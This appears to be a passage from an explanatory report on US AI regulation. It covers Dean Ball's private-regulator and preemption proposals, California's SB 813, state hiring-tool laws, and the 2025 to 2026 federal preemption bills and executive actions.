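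Competition could also make the regulators lenient, since developers would choose their own. Under Ball's safeguard, the commission could revoke a negligent regulator's license, and every company that regulator had certified would then lose its liability protection. A careful company would therefore have a reason to avoid a lax regulator. But the commission would probably act only after a serious accident, and if most of the industry had joined the same regulator, officials might hesitate to expose all those companies to lawsuits at once.

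California's SB 813 put a similar idea before the legislature in 2025. Its sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the private bodies. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he published his proposal, though he wrote that the views were his alone. The original bill went further than his proposal by protecting businesses that used a certified AI system as well as its developer, and by making an exception only for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the pedestrian's family could not sue the company or the developer.

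The committee's staff also warned that the private bodies would have a reason to lower their standards to attract clients, and that developers would do the minimum to stay certified. The Consumer Attorneys of California added that the shield was unnecessary, because a company can already tell a court that it followed good industry standards. The bill's author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to weaken the shield so that courts would presume a certified developer had taken due care, but a victim could present evidence that it hadn't.

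Even that protection was gone by the time SB 813 became law in the late summer of 2026. The official summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) mentions no protection from lawsuits. The state will choose independent organizations with expertise in assessing AI risks, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the framework as voluntary. A developer that takes part can still improve its reputation, which Ball had thought might matter more to AI companies than a standard government fine, but it doesn't get the legal protection that was the main incentive to join in Ball's proposal.

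In May 2026, Illinois legislators instead passed a bill that would require large frontier developers to hire outside auditors every year. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, so at least some developers may accept outside audits without getting protection from lawsuits in return.

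## State AI laws and federal preemption

Illinois has since joined California and New York in enacting a law on frontier AI. All three laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Other states have passed narrower rules, for example on hiring software. Ball has argued since 2024 that Congress should take over part of this regulation, though he has changed his mind about which part.

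### What Congress can do and a president can't

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also forbid states from regulating a subject, or regulate it so thoroughly that courts see no room left for state rules. If a federal law's wording is unclear, courts often presume that Congress meant to leave state law in place. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* noted that this presumption might lead judges to read a ban on state AI laws as covering only laws directly about AI.

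Congress can't give orders to state legislatures. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from legalizing sports betting, because it gave commands to the states instead of regulating private people and businesses. A preemption law for AI would have to apply to private companies, for example by giving developers a right to sell a model without meeting certain state requirements.

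A president can't preempt state law with an executive order alone. The president can use an order to direct federal agencies, such as by having the Justice Department sue a state or having an agency use a power Congress has already given it. But companies must obey the state law until a court blocks it or a valid federal rule overrides it.

What Congress puts in place of the state rules also matters. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes preemption as replacing state laws with national standards. If Congress replaced SB 53, California's transparency law, with a similar national standard, developers would still have to publish safety frameworks. A moratorium would block state rules without replacing them, so developers could drop their frameworks unless another law required them. Congress could also set a national baseline or let states apply for waivers, two options that Hung (2026) considers.

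### Ball's case for national rules

Ball first made the case for federal preemption in detail while at the Mercatus Center, in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* (Ball and Rozenshtein 2024), written with the law professor Alan Rozenshtein. They were mainly concerned with who should decide how much AI risk the country accepts. Most of the leading AI labs are in California, so its legislature could make that decision for the whole country, even though most Americans have no vote there. They also doubted that a state with a $60 billion deficit could hire enough experts, or that legislators without access to classified intelligence could weigh safety against national security.

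Ball and Rozenshtein also argued that a state that regulates how developers build a frontier model affects everyone who uses it, because developers have to sell the model to as many customers as possible to recover its cost. They pointed out that electrical outlets and cellular standards don't vary from state to state. They didn't want Congress to wait and see whether state laws became too onerous, because companies plan their AI investments years in advance.

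California's rules on car emissions are a counterexample, since manufacturers often follow them nationwide. When Ball and colleagues discussed this on Lawfare's podcast in July 2024, Rozenshtein answered that Californians breathe the smog, whereas a bioweapon that threatened all life would not be a problem particular to California. This reply is not very strong, because a state doesn't usually need a unique stake in a danger before it can protect its residents from it. Rozenshtein argued only that Congress was the better place to decide, not that California's SB 1047 was unconstitutional.

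Ball and Rozenshtein's 2024 plan would have preempted state rules about models themselves, such as licensing, mandatory technical standards and most liability for what users do. It left a lot to the states, which could still decide whether they wanted AI in job searches or customer service. On the podcast, Ball called this kind of experimentation a possible advantage over China and France, which have no comparable state governments. He and Rozenshtein admitted that nobody can draw a perfectly clean line between a model and its uses.

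After he left the White House, Ball drafted his own bill, which he presented in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* in the fall of 2025. The bill would have barred states for three years from passing AI laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, mental health or disclosure. The ban would have covered only laws aimed at AI developers, so a state could still have restricted how therapists and schools use AI, or which systems its own agencies buy.

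In return, developers would face permanent federal disclosure duties. Those that spent heavily on research would have to explain how they test for and reduce severe risks. Those with widely used language models would have to publish a specification of how each model should behave, including any changes for children. Ball used separate triggers because a company can fall into one group and not the other. Character.AI has popular companion chatbots but probably a modest research budget, while Safe Superintelligence spends large sums and plans to sell nothing until it has built superintelligence.

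Ball had also changed his position on liability. In 2024 he wanted to stop states from creating their own liability rules for developers. His 2025 bill kept the existing common law, the judge-made law that includes most tort liability, and he thought it would probably serve well for at least a few years. Civil rights, privacy and consumer protection laws would also still apply to AI as they do to other technologies.

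Ball's bill falls between a national standard and a moratorium. Federal disclosure duties would replace state ones, but no new federal rule would replace the state laws on pricing, discrimination or mental health. Ball acknowledged that preemption usually works best when people agree on what the rules should be, and that they don't agree about AI. He saw the three years partly as time to work this out.

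### A hiring tool in Colorado, Texas and California

Ball worried that AI discrimination laws would burden ordinary businesses. Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required many companies, including ones outside the AI industry, to assess their systems for bias. The original Texas bill, HB 1709, took a similar approach, and Ball criticized its broad wording for the same reason. He also thought that existing laws covered much of what people do with AI. For example, employers can't legally discriminate by race or sex, whatever software they use.

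Texas legislators replaced the bill with a much narrower one, HB 149, which became law in June 2025. In May 2026, before Colorado's act had taken effect, the state replaced it with a law that imposes no duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

A hypothetical company that sells software to employers in all three states illustrates how much the remaining rules differ. Its software reads job applications and scores each applicant, and employers use the scores to decide whom to interview.

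Texas's HB 149, in force since January 2026, prohibits companies from building or selling an AI hiring tool with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. If a tool gives lower scores to one group, that alone does not prove intent. Companies don't have to write an impact assessment, and private employers don't have to tell applicants about the tool. If the attorney general finds a violation, the company has 60 days to fix it.

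California is stricter. It finalized two sets of AI regulations in 2025, as Ogletree Deakins noted. The civil rights rules, which took effect that October, apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated tools, so an employer can be liable for unjustified unequal results even if nobody intended them. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years, and a company that screens applicants on an employer's behalf may be liable as the employer's agent. The law doesn't require bias testing, but evidence of testing can help in court. From January 2027, the state's privacy rules will require many employers to notify applicants when a tool largely replaces human judgment.

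The new No Robo Bosses Act adds no requirements for this company because the tool is for hiring. The act stops California employers from relying only on AI to fire or discipline workers, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026). Newsom vetoed a broader version in 2025 that would have required notice to job applicants.

In December 2026, no Colorado law specific to AI imposes duties on the company, though ordinary discrimination law applies. The state's new act takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The company will then have to tell employers the tool's intended uses, known limitations and kinds of training data. It must also explain how to monitor the tool and review its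 results, tell employers about important updates, and keep records for three years.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) will require employers to tell applicants that they use the tool. If the score contributes to a rejection, the employer has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's part in it. The applicant can then correct mistaken data and ask for a human to reconsider, as far as that is commercially reasonable. The bill does not cover a tool that only summarizes applications for a person to read, so the company could avoid these duties by removing the scores.

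A company could probably manage these differences, since the documents it writes for Colorado would be useful to its customers elsewhere. The changes in Colorado's law have been harder to plan for. Legislators delayed the 2024 act from February to June 30, 2026, and then replaced it about six weeks before that date. Anyone who prepared early wasted some of the work. This supports Ball's complaint about premature laws, but it also suggests that states can correct their mistakes without help from Congress.

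### The case for the states

The main argument for state laws is that Congress has not passed its own. *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States Off at the Knees* (Hester and Marcus, 2025), a May 2025 letter supported by legislators from several states, opposed a ban on state regulation. Katie Fry Hester is a Democratic state senator in Maryland, and Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry. They argued that Congress had done "almost nothing" about the public's concerns and now wanted to stop anyone else from acting. The letter also appeared as the New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*.

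David Rubenstein, a law professor at Washburn University, argued on Lawfare's podcast that states could pass laws that a divided Congress couldn't, because one party controlled both the legislature and the governor's office in 40 states. He thought state laws might also satisfy more people, since a single national law might please only half the country, while conservative and liberal states could each choose the rules their voters preferred. Letting states choose works well for hiring tools but less well for frontier models, because a Texan may use a model that its developer has changed to satisfy California.

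States can also try different rules and compare the results. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that they were doing this with frontier AI through June 2026. Ball accepts this argument for many uses of AI, but states have little to compare if a developer follows the strictest state's rules everywhere.

Rubenstein's example of data privacy supports both sides of the preemption debate. Companies fought a national privacy law for years, so California passed its own, and by 2024 he thought about 14 states had one. When Congress took up a bipartisan bill, preemption became one of the main obstacles because states with stronger laws refused to accept less protection. He concluded that AI companies should want a federal law soon, before more states pass laws they will want to defend. But he could not imagine Congress abandoning AI safety altogether while also barring states from addressing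 it.

Many Republicans also defend state authority. In June 2025, 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, urged Congress to drop its proposed ban on state AI laws. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida later pointed out that an executive order can't preempt a state legislature. These conservatives see child safety and local self-government as reasons to let states regulate AI, while Ball fears that state laws will burden a national industry.

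Florida's Republican attorney general has gone much further than most Democrats. He wants to stop OpenAI from developing its AI products until a court decides they are safe, according to CBS News' *Can states try to regulate AI technology?* (2026). This is the kind of state action Ball warned about in his 2024 article, since a court order in Florida could affect users across the country. Yet his 2025 bill might not prevent it, because the bill preserves general state laws that apply to AI.

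### From the moratorium to the bills of 2026

The ban that the governors opposed began in the House as a ten-year moratorium inside a budget bill. Senators renamed it a "temporary pause", shortened it to five years, added exceptions and tied it to new federal money for broadband. On July 1, 2025, they voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The Institute for Law & AI said the moratorium would have eliminated nearly all state law aimed at AI and "replaced it with nothing." Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Moratorium Goes Down in Flames*, discussed the moratorium's confusing wording and the procedural problems of putting it in a budget bill.

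Ball was a White House official at the time and helped write the AI Action Plan, which came out three weeks later and took a milder approach. It told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding, and to limit the funding if those rules might undermine its purpose. It also said that the federal government should not interfere with states' rights to pass prudent laws. A state could therefore keep a strict law but risk losing money. At the plan's launch, Trump went further and called for a federal framework to replace state regulation. Ball later said he had been honored to hear him say this in person.

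Supporters of preemption tried again that fall through the annual defense bill and failed. On December 11, Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome laws and put some of the broadband money for states with those laws at risk. The order criticized Colorado's AI discrimination law by name but could not repeal it. Ball, who was at FAI by then, had published a bill that fall under which Congress would preempt state AI laws, which it has the power to do.

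In March 2026, the White House sent Congress a proposal for a national standard that would stop states from regulating the development of AI. States would keep their general laws, including those that protect children, and would still control their own use of AI. Ball, still at FAI, approved of the proposal, which was close to the division between models and uses that he and Rozenshtein had suggested in 2024.

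Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had led the effort to remove the moratorium, released a draft that month that would override at least some state AI laws. House Democrats introduced the GUARDRAILS Act to protect the states' role, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Blackburn's shift suggests that some conservatives objected less to preemption itself than to preemption without federal protections.

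In June, House members Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state laws on model development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). States could still regulate how people used AI. In July, the two introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, with mandatory safety frameworks and independent assessments.

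According to Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, the bill applies to companies that invest heavily in AI research and development. Ball and Ramakrishnan had recommended the same kind of trigger in 2025, although this does not show that they influenced the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticized the bill's preemption of state safeguards and its lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

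In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that went further. It would require frontier developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests. The bill would be a difficult trade for Ball, because it would combine the national rules he wants with a government power to withhold approval, which light-touch regulation is supposed to avoid.

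Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. OpenAI, which Ball joined after making his detailed preemption proposals, also has an interest in the outcome. In September 2026, its top strategist was calling the state-by-state route "reverse federalism", while its president was helping to fund a political group that wants to preempt state AI laws, according to Stan's *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (2026).

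None of these federal bills has become law, and any that Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 will expire. The administration has meanwhile turned to voluntary promises. At the start of October, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and said they had made a "morally binding" agreement on safety. A day later, Newsom signed another set of California AI laws (Maxwell, 2026, *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*).
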